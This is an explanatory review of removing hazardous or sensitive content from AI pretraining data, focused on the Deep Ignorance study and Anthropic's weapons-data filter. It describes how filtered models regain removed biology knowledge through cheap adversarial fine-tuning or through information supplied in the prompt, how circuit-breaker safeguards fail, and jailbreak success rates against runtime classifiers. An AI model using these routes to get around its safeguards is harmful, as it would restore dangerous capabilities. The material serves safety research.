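# How Feasible Is It to Remove Hazardous or Sensitive Content from AI Training Data?

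## What removing content from a training corpus involves

Pretraining filtering removes chosen content from a pretraining corpus, the collection of text, images or other data on which an AI model first learns. Some developers filter so that a model will lack knowledge useful for building weapons, while others want to keep personal records or illegal images out of the corpus. Several teams have built such filters and published the results. Other developers have argued, some of them in legal proceedings, that it is impractical to remove targeted content from collections this large.

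### Pretraining and the size of a corpus

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and uses by far the most data. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and most of its skills. Later stages mainly shape how it behaves as an assistant.

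Most training text comes from the web, and there is too much of it for people to read, so any removal has to be automatic. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. RedPajama-v2, another public corpus, holds about 30 trillion tokens according to *UltraX* (2026), and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 10.6 trillion for one recent model. The web corpus RefinedWeb has about 968 million documents, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026).

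Developers already discard most of the data they collect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) calculates that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used corpus, keeps 2.1% of its original pool after deduplication and quality filtering. This filtering doesn't target hazards, but it shows that scoring every document and discarding those that fail is ordinary practice. The paper also found that models trained on the whole pool eventually overtook models trained on the filtered versions. Discarded text therefore has some value, which is lost when a hazard filter removes harmless documents by mistake.

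Developers remove content before training because removing knowledge afterwards has proved fragile. A model does not store each document separately, and what it learns from one is spread across parameters it also uses for everything else. Unlearning methods try to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it further on examples of what it should lose, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that studies keep exposing their weaknesses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cut a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and the method did not stop people from retraining the hazardous knowledge into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *Deep Ignorance*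 (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps or fewer of adversarial fine-tuning (further training meant to undo a safeguard) consistently defeat earlier attempts at tamper resistance. One explanation, which it quotes from earlier research, is that late training puts a thin wrapper over a capability that survives underneath. A model that never trained on the material should have much less of that capability to recover.

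### The tools, from cheapest to dearest

The method that requires the least computation is matching against known files. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every item in the corpus and compares it with the hashes of items that someone has already identified. This finds copies quickly and with few false matches, but it misses new images and paraphrases of known text.

O'Brien and colleagues built a keyword list by using a language model to extract 6,178 terms from papers on potentially dangerous biology, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. On their broader test set, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. This is because terms such as "coronaviruses" appear in vaccine trials and news reports as well as in papers on altering a virus.

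A classifier is a program, usually a small trained model, that scores the text as a whole. The simplest kind, such as FastText, works from words and pairs of words. Others, which need more compute, are small language models that take in whole passages. All of them learn from labelled examples, which somebody has to find or make; O'Brien and colleagues assembled 198,184 for training. Running a classifier takes much less compute than training a model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens for harmfulness in 579 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model on less than half that much text took about 6,300 GPU-hours. Scoring should take a smaller share of the compute for larger models, because the compute it needs depends on the corpus and not on the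 size of the model trained on it.

A developer can also give a large language model a written description of the unwanted content and have it judge each document. This method is the best at applying criteria that no word list could capture, but it takes far more computation than the others. Minder and colleagues estimated that using large models to annotate 102 million documents, roughly a tenth of a trillion-token corpus, would take between 10,800 and 1.7 million GPU-hours. Their models had to write a short comment on each document, so a yes-or-no answer would take less computation. Even so, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) judged the company's large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole corpus and used a much smaller one. Developers can also combine methods, as O'Brien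 and colleagues did when they used a classifier to check only the documents that their keyword list had flagged.

### What a classifier's score means

A classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of the unwanted content that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed content that was unwanted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. One of O'Brien and colleagues' classifiers removed 2.02% of the documents in the final phase of training at a threshold of 0.5, and 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105.

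Missed documents and false alarms both affect the trained model. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge, notes that missed documents remain available for ordinary training, while false alarms remove text from the retain domain, the knowledge a filter is meant to leave intact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that when labelling is nearly perfect, even a small rise in the error rate makes filtering much less effective. It also found that a very low threshold, with high recall and poor precision, can work well if the model is large enough, though the model loses some of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

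Researchers often report a single figure, F1, which combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, but even a high score on a test set doesn't guarantee good performance on a training corpus, because precision depends on how common the unwanted content is. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of 1 billion documents is hazardous, and a classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. Here is how it performs on that corpus and on a test set that is half hazardous and half harmless.

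| | Corpus | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 999,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 950,000 | 950 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 50,000 | 50 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990,000 | 10 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 99% |
| F1 | about 0.16 | about 0.97 |

The classifier is the same in every column. A filter can score an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced set and still remove more than ten harmless documents for every hazardous one. To reach even 50% precision on this corpus, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless document in a thousand. To judge what a filter will do, readers need its recall, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags) and the share of the real corpus that it removes.

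A filter with poor precision can still be useful. The one in the example removes about 1.1% of the corpus, far less than routine quality filtering does. The damage depends on which documents it removes by mistake. If they were scattered over the whole web, the loss would hardly matter. But if the corpus held 20 million documents on biology and medicine and all the false alarms were among them, half of that material would disappear. The 50,000 documents the filter misses may also matter, since the collection of papers that researchers commonly use to represent hazardous biology has 24,453.

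Chaining classifiers helps here too. Of the 10.94 million documents that the example's filter flags, nearly 9% are hazardous, up from 0.1% before filtering. Applying a second classifier of the same quality to only those documents would raise precision to about 90% and lower overall recall to about 90%. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because classifiers often misclassify the same documents.

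Real filters also produce many false alarms when hazardous documents are rare. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, recheck 975 documents that their small classifier had scored as "severe". Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were lookups of who owns a website, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. Since the classifier had scored 1.0% of all documents as "severe", the confirmed cases make up about 0.03% of the corpus, a smaller share than the hazardous documents in the example. The audit covered only documents already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't measure how many the classifier missed.

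Test sets can also be lopsided in the other direction. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a safety classifier for Polish on a public set in which 97% of the items carry the label "crime". A program that gives every item only the label "crime" scores an F1 of 0.910 on this set. Chen and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 for their two best classifiers, but they used test documents that language models had written for the purpose, and they suspect that real training documents differ.

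### Removing a field of knowledge and removing particular items

To remove a field of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, a developer has to remove enough material on the subject that the model cannot learn it. The subject has no clear boundary with ordinary virology, and much of it is dual-use, meaning it has beneficial as well as harmful applications. The removal succeeds if the trained model lacks the skill, even if some documents on the subject remain in the corpus.

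When the aim is to remove particular items, such as one person's medical record or an illegal photograph, every miss matters, however little the model learns from it. A filter that catches 95% of the illegal photographs leaves the other 5% in the developer's possession. On the other hand, the boundaries are often clearer than when removing a whole subject, lookups against known files become useful, and a developer can sometimes cut out a telephone number and keep the rest of the page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes mostly this kind of removal, which would not keep a model from learning virology. Beam's developers deleted duplicate passages so that the model would memorise less, removed or redacted some categories of personal data, and took out sexual content.

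Filtering for toxic language fits neither description well. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. This conjecture fits the results so far, and it is a reason not to assume that a result about one kind of content applies to another.

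### Five things "infeasible" can mean

When a developer says that removing content is infeasible, the word can stand for at least five claims.

1. The content cannot be found. No tool picks it out reliably enough, or nobody can define it well enough to build one. Recall, measured on real documents, is the test.
2. Finding it costs too much. This is a question of computing time and labour. For O'Brien and colleagues, building and running the full filter added 0.83% to the computation of training the model. The claim has a legal relative in "disproportionate effort", a ground on which some duties towards the people in a dataset fall away or soften.
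3. Useful knowledge goes with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines and could also help someone modify a pathogen. Removing all such content, it argues, would severely degrade legitimate scientific, medical and security uses.
4. The capability survives or returns. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may piece together a dangerous skill from harmless material, and that users can put the missing knowledge back by supplying it in a prompt or by fine-tuning. Something similar happens with pictures: in *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on data from which a filter had removed everything it flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images 13–23% of the time.
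5. The model is already trained. The developer could clean the corpus, but the model in use has learned from the old one, and the dependable remedy is to train again. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues that meant about 15,600 GPU-hours each, or five days on 128 chips. The largest commercial models need vastly more.

Evidence against one claim does not refute the others. For example, a filter that needs little computing time answers the second claim but has no bearing on the fourth. Addressing one claim can also make another harder to answer. A developer who lowers the filter's threshold to catch more of the content loses more useful text, and one who uses a large model as judge to spare the useful text needs more computing time. The fifth claim is an objection to acting late, so it does not apply to a model that has not been trained yet.

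### WMDP, the usual test of what a model still knows

Testing the fourth claim means measuring residual capability, which is what a filtered model can still do in the forget domain (the knowledge the filter is meant to remove), whether unaided, with tools or after further training. Most researchers test weapons-related knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Their paper reports 4,157 questions, but according to *ICCU* (2026), the released set has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

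The questions cover topics that precede dangerous weapons knowledge, are closely related to it or form a component of it, because a public test of the knowledge itself would be a hazard. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions were a good substitute by comparing them with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This supports the biology part of the test, but Li and colleagues report no such check for cybersecurity or chemistry.

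Li and colleagues' reasoning implies that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Scores should also be compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A fall from 50% to 30% cuts the raw score by two fifths but the margin over chance by four fifths.

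Some of that margin comes from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When three language models were shown only the answer options, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team therefore also reports results on the remaining 868 questions, and on a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Because the tricks still work after filtering, older results on the full set can make a filter look weaker than it is.

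WMDP could also make a filter look stronger than it is. The collection of papers that accompanies the test includes papers that the question writers had used, and O'Brien and colleagues drew both their keywords and many of their classifier's training examples from that collection. A filter built from those papers is likely to work best on the topics the test covers, and its effect on other hazardous biology is harder to know. The test's multiple-choice questions measure recall of facts, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that real assistance with a biological weapon may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or carrying out long tasks with tools.

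## Deep Ignorance: filtering biological threat knowledge from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiment at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *Deep Ignorance* first appeared in August 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a revised version in 2026. Several large developers had mentioned filtering hazardous text from their training data, but none had disclosed precisely what they removed, how much, or how this affected the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of models from scratch that differed only in their data, so any difference between a filtered model and the unfiltered one comes from the filter or from chance variation between training runs.

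Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion came from a richer mix of 50% web pages, 30% academic and encyclopedic writing, and 20% instructions and answers to questions. The team included more scientific text in this final phase than is usual so that the unfiltered model would learn much of the knowledge WMDP tests, which filtering could then be shown to prevent.

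### How the filter worked

The team drew its keywords from WMDP's 24,453 hazardous papers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extracted the terms and then checked whether each one, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms that were frequent enough in the hazardous papers relative to general biology papers. The resulting list is still broad and includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the names of common laboratory enzymes.

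About nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus. In the complete pipeline, the rest go to a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to tell hazardous papers from other text. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold.

The classifier's hazardous examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in lectures or exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged.

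The two filtered models that carry the main results did not use the complete pipeline throughout.

| Model | Main corpus (500 billion tokens) | Final phase (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Keyword list only, 8.42% of documents removed | Keyword list only, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | Keyword list only, 8.42% removed | Keyword list, then classifier, 4.96% removed |

The classifier was not applied to either model's main corpus, which supplied more than 90% of the training text, so most of the filtering behind the paper's headline results was keyword matching.

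The team preferred removing too much to removing too little, and most of the roughly 34.5 million documents that the keyword search removed from the main corpus were probably harmless. For another model, the team did run the classifier on the main corpus, with a threshold of 0.5. This removed only 0.94% of the documents, or about one in nine of those the keyword list had flagged.

The team did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work. Instead, they looked at random samples of what the filters had removed, which included a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked like false alarms. The team cites the trained models'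 low scores on WMDP as evidence that the filters caught enough hazardous text. That is reasonable when the aim is to remove a field of knowledge rather than particular items.

### What the filter cost

Building the complete pipeline and running it on both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which adds 0.83% to the roughly 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The weak filter adds less, 0.61%, because it skips the classifier for the main corpus. About two thirds of the complete pipeline's computation went to large language models that labeled and rewrote examples for the classifier. Scoring the flagged documents took about 0.25% as much computation as training the model.

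This share falls as the model grows, because only the training computation depends on the model's size. For these runs, the team calculated

training operations ≈ 8.32 × parameters × tokens

With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives the 3.14 × 10²² operations above. Training a model of about 69 billion parameters on the same corpus would take ten times as many operations. Filtering would still take 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, so its share would fall by a factor of ten, to about 0.08%.

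Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the corpus also grew tenfold, scoring it would take ten times the computation, but the developer would need to make the labelled examples only once. Filtering would then add about 0.03%.

The filter looks more demanding when measured in chip time. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,600 needed to train one model. But at the speed the team reached in training, the classifier would need fewer than 40 of those chip-hours for its scoring. The chips were probably idle for much of the run, since the keyword search uses ordinary processors. A developer could do that search on cheaper machines and reuse the filtered corpus for any number of models.

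Labelled papers may be harder to obtain than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's existing collection of hazardous biology papers. They say the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. For comparison, the computing contract for all their pretraining runs was $476,000. A developer who wanted to filter a different field would first need a similar collection, and the 0.83% figure does not include the expert labour of making one.

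### What the models lost and kept

The table gives scores in percent. A lower score on the three WMDP tests means that the filter worked better, and random guessing would score 25%. Higher scores are better on the general tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene.

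| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, answer options never shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
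| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the models' scores down to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the answer options. The drop was only partial on multiple-choice questions. Even with the easily guessed questions excluded, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and the strong filter removed about two fifths. Some of the remaining margin may still reflect test-taking skill, since the filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

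The team also tested whether the filtered models did badly only because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model further on nearly 99,000 such questions, after using the keyword list to remove those related to biology. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap remained, which makes missing knowledge the more likely explanation.

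The unfiltered model had not learned much of this material. The team stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtered models. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 72.4%. A model trained for longer would also have more chances to learn from the documents a filter misses, so these results do not show that the same filter would keep a stronger model's score near chance.

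Filtering did little damage to the models' general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA deserves little weight, because that score also rose by eight to ten points when the team trained the models on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that discarding nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

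The team had also taken steps to limit the harm. They trained the filtered models on their smaller corpora slightly more than once, to match the number of tokens used for the unfiltered model. For the weak filter, they replaced the documents removed from the final training phase with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

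The general tests are less informative about the legitimate knowledge closest to the hazard. Deep Ignorance tests high-school and college biology separately, but leaves virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap with WMDP. A filter aimed at dangerous viruses is most likely to remove useful text in those two excluded subjects. The samples of removed documents include a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease. A model could lose much of this kind of medical knowledge with little change in its average score across MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

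### Training the knowledge back in

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They count a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline on WMDP afterwards. The filtered models met this definition. They regained some of the lost performance as the scores of all the models rose, but the team describes them as "still noticeably worse" than the baseline when the attack ended.

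The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model could not see the options together. Filtering held up better under fine-tuning. The model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of training on hazardous papers. Its safeguard also failed after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Many users fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes and could disable a fragile safeguard without meaning to.

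O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperforms safeguards of this kind by more than a factor of ten. The margin is smaller in other comparisons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that, in 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method, though that study removed medical knowledge and measured full recovery.

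The attack was also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported using two H200 chips for about 17 hours, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues assume that this covered all four fine-tuning runs and that a chip-hour costs $5, and they allow about 10 chip-hours for one full run. If the 17 hours were for a single run, it would cost about $170. Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

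Maiwald and colleagues describe $50 as the cost of reversing the safeguard and recovering the lost performance, but that sum pays for the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, which recovered only part of the loss. Still, the extra training needed for full recovery is unlikely to protect a model for long. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more. Even if full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost about $500 on Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions.

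The number of attack steps a model withstands is also an unreliable measure of what knowledge it lacks. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models. After a short attack, the filtered model scored 45.3% on held-out questions and the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. They found that this apparent advantage of filtering could shrink or reverse after a low-compute change that left each model's initial behaviour the same.

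O'Brien and colleagues expect data, rather than computing time, to be an attacker's main obstacle. Because WMDP cost $200,000 to build, they reason that a good collection of hazardous text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. The obstacle is small for the knowledge WMDP tests, because they took the papers for their attack from an existing collection. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble, but the team notes that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting data relates to an attack's success. As a precaution, they did not release the text their filters removed.

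Deep Ignorance distinguishes resistance from robustness. It does not predict that a filtered model will withstand unlimited training on good data, but it expresses hope that the filter will be enough against people who have little data. The evidence supports this limited claim. Filtering makes the removed knowledge harder to restore for someone without the relevant papers, but someone who has them and can fine-tune a model could restore it for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

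### Training on false documents

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They reasoned that an attacker would then have to undo the wrong answers as well as supply the right ones. An Anthropic team had earlier changed a model's beliefs with artificial documents.

O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make two false versions of the hazardous papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would probably miss. The other replaced the original science with misused terms from high-school cell biology, which made it close to nonsense. They mixed these documents into the final training phase of models whose data had already been through the strong filter.

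The false documents slightly slowed the return of knowledge as measured by multiple-choice questions. They did not help on other measures, and they often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, even though false statements should not teach a model correct facts. The team suspects that the documents made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it pick plausible answers, and that the scattered errors did not form a coherent set of false beliefs.

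If nonsense about biology can raise a WMDP score, familiarity with the vocabulary may partly explain why the filtered models still score above chance. It may also explain part of the recovery after fine-tuning, since the hazardous papers contain vocabulary as well as facts.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

A user may be able to get around the filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the hazardous collection. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly matched the unfiltered model's score when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

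The filter removed facts about dangerous biology, but the models could still understand texts about it. This is hard to avoid, because a model that understands general biology and can follow a scientific text will also understand much of a text on a hazardous subject. A search tool could supply such texts automatically, an objection Anthropic has raised about its own filter.

This weakness is probably smaller in practice than it appears in the test. The team designed the test so that the model only had to find the answer in the abstract. Helping someone carry out a long laboratory project would mean combining many sources, noticing what they leave out and dealing with failed experiments. Missing background knowledge might matter more there, but the experiment did not test that.

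O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering the questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. But fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, and none of the team's models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. For an open-weight model, adding circuit breaking therefore helps mainly against people who do not modify the model.

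Deep Ignorance gives one reason to worry less about search tools: a person who can search for the information could also read it without a model's help. This argument is strongest for a model that only repeats what it finds, and weaker for one that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or work through hundreds of papers.

The same weakness could be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer could train it without the dual-use material and keep that material in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could search. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get much of the missing knowledge through the prompt, while other users would have a model that never learned it.

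## Anthropic's weapons-data filter and its decision not to rely on it

In August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Chen and colleagues published a filtering experiment from Anthropic. They targeted a wider range of material than *Deep Ignorance* did, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and concluded that a filter could make a model safer without making it much less useful. Within six months, an Anthropic employee publicly explained why the company did not think filtering was the right defence against chemical and biological weapons.

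### Choosing a classifier

The team tried six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least computation measured how often a document used names from a list of CBRN terms that call for caution. FastText, the word-based classifier, needed a little more. Two methods compared an ordinary model with one that had been fine-tuned on weapons text or given examples of it in its prompt. If the ordinary model predicted a document much less well, the document was probably about weapons. The other two methods relied on a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the description directly, and in the other, a much smaller model learned from labelled examples.

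Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the test documents, producing the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and the harmless ones by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. It scored slightly higher than the small model on this set, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94, but the small model was cheaper to run and did the main scan.

The ranking did not hold when the team trained models on the filtered text. They compared the small model alone, the small model plus the list of names, and the small model plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step check. Adding the names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude made the filter worse, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

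If the two-step filter removed only documents that failed both checks, it removed less than the small model did alone. That could explain a weaker effect, but not why the score was higher than the unfiltered model's. The higher score may be due to chance. Besides the mismatch between real documents and the ones Claude wrote for the test, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. Either way, the F1 scores were a poor guide to how well the filters worked in training.

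### What the 33% reduction means

For each comparison, the team trained a pair of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. With the small classifier and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing:

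(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The margin was small, so removing a third of it meant about three fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Each accuracy has an error of 0.4 points, so the 33% is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed 42% and 46% of their model's margin on the full biology test.

The unfiltered model had learned little to begin with. It beat guessing by less than a third of the 27.8-point margin that O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had on WMDP biology, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has learned the subject well. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of the corpus that the filter removed. They also chose the threshold after trying several, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

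Chen and colleagues checked whether filtering hurt performance on prose, code, mathematics, all of MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the chosen threshold, none of these showed a significant drop, though the mathematics results were noisy. When the filter was too aggressive, the main losses were in chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore the weapons knowledge, leaving that for future work.

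### Wei's case against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, gave the company's reasons in a post on X that AI safety researchers were discussing by early February 2026. He first explained why filtering is attractive. If a model knows little about a dangerous subject, its developer doesn't need to worry about jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) or thieves copying its parameters.

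His main objection was that dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Anthropic had found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on its models' abilities in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He was not convinced that reducing the risk would be worth this loss.

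The strength of this objection depends on how much a dangerous skill overlaps with legitimate work. Vaccine researchers routinely grow cells, keep samples sterile and work out why an experiment failed, and someone working on a weapon would need to do the same. A narrow filter leaves this knowledge in the corpus, along with textbooks from which a capable model might infer some of what was removed. A filter broad enough to remove the knowledge would also deprive vaccine researchers of it. If most of the skill is shared, no filtering threshold will give a good result.

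Chen and colleagues' headline figure, a 33% reduction, represents a fall of 2.9 points, which could also fairly be called a relatively small effect. Their results are therefore closer to Wei's account than they first appear. Some readers of Wei's post asked what had changed since August. Possibly nothing had, but Wei gave no figures and may have been describing other experiments.

Wei's second objection was that models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so they depend less on what they learned in training. He added that Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of data, but that filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse. One commenter argued that even if a filter removed all of the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, a model with web search could still find it. The developer would then need to train the model not to use what it found, or to monitor its conversations,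 and the commenter reasoned that these safeguards would make the filter unnecessary.

That conclusion follows only if the other safeguards are reliable. Search also has drawbacks that stored knowledge does not. A commenter on Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' July 2026 post about related research pointed out that a model without virology knowledge might have to read millions of tokens of text before it could help. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can check all of that text because it passes through the prompt. Filtering would therefore make misuse slower and easier to notice, even if it could not prevent it.

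Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He did not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use, or for papers on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from causing harm. Chen and colleagues had suggested something similar for papers describing how AI systems could deceive or sabotage. The entanglement objection is weaker in these cases, because most users would hardly notice if a model lacked this knowledge.

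### The alternative Anthropic preferred

Wei favoured Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's conversations as they happen. Like Chen and colleagues' best classifiers, they follow written rules, but they do not filter the training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public challenge, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

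These classifiers are much easier to change than a training corpus. In a test of how quickly it could respond to new jailbreaks, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Correcting a mistake in a pretraining filter requires retraining the model. This difference matters most when the definition of hazardous content is likely to change, which was part of Wei's argument.

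Screening also hinders legitimate biology. In the same test, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless questions in one advanced biology set, up from 17.9%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained the classifier for a 2026 model to allow a wider range of benign requests. The alternative to filtering training data therefore has its own drawback for science, although Anthropic could reduce it after release.

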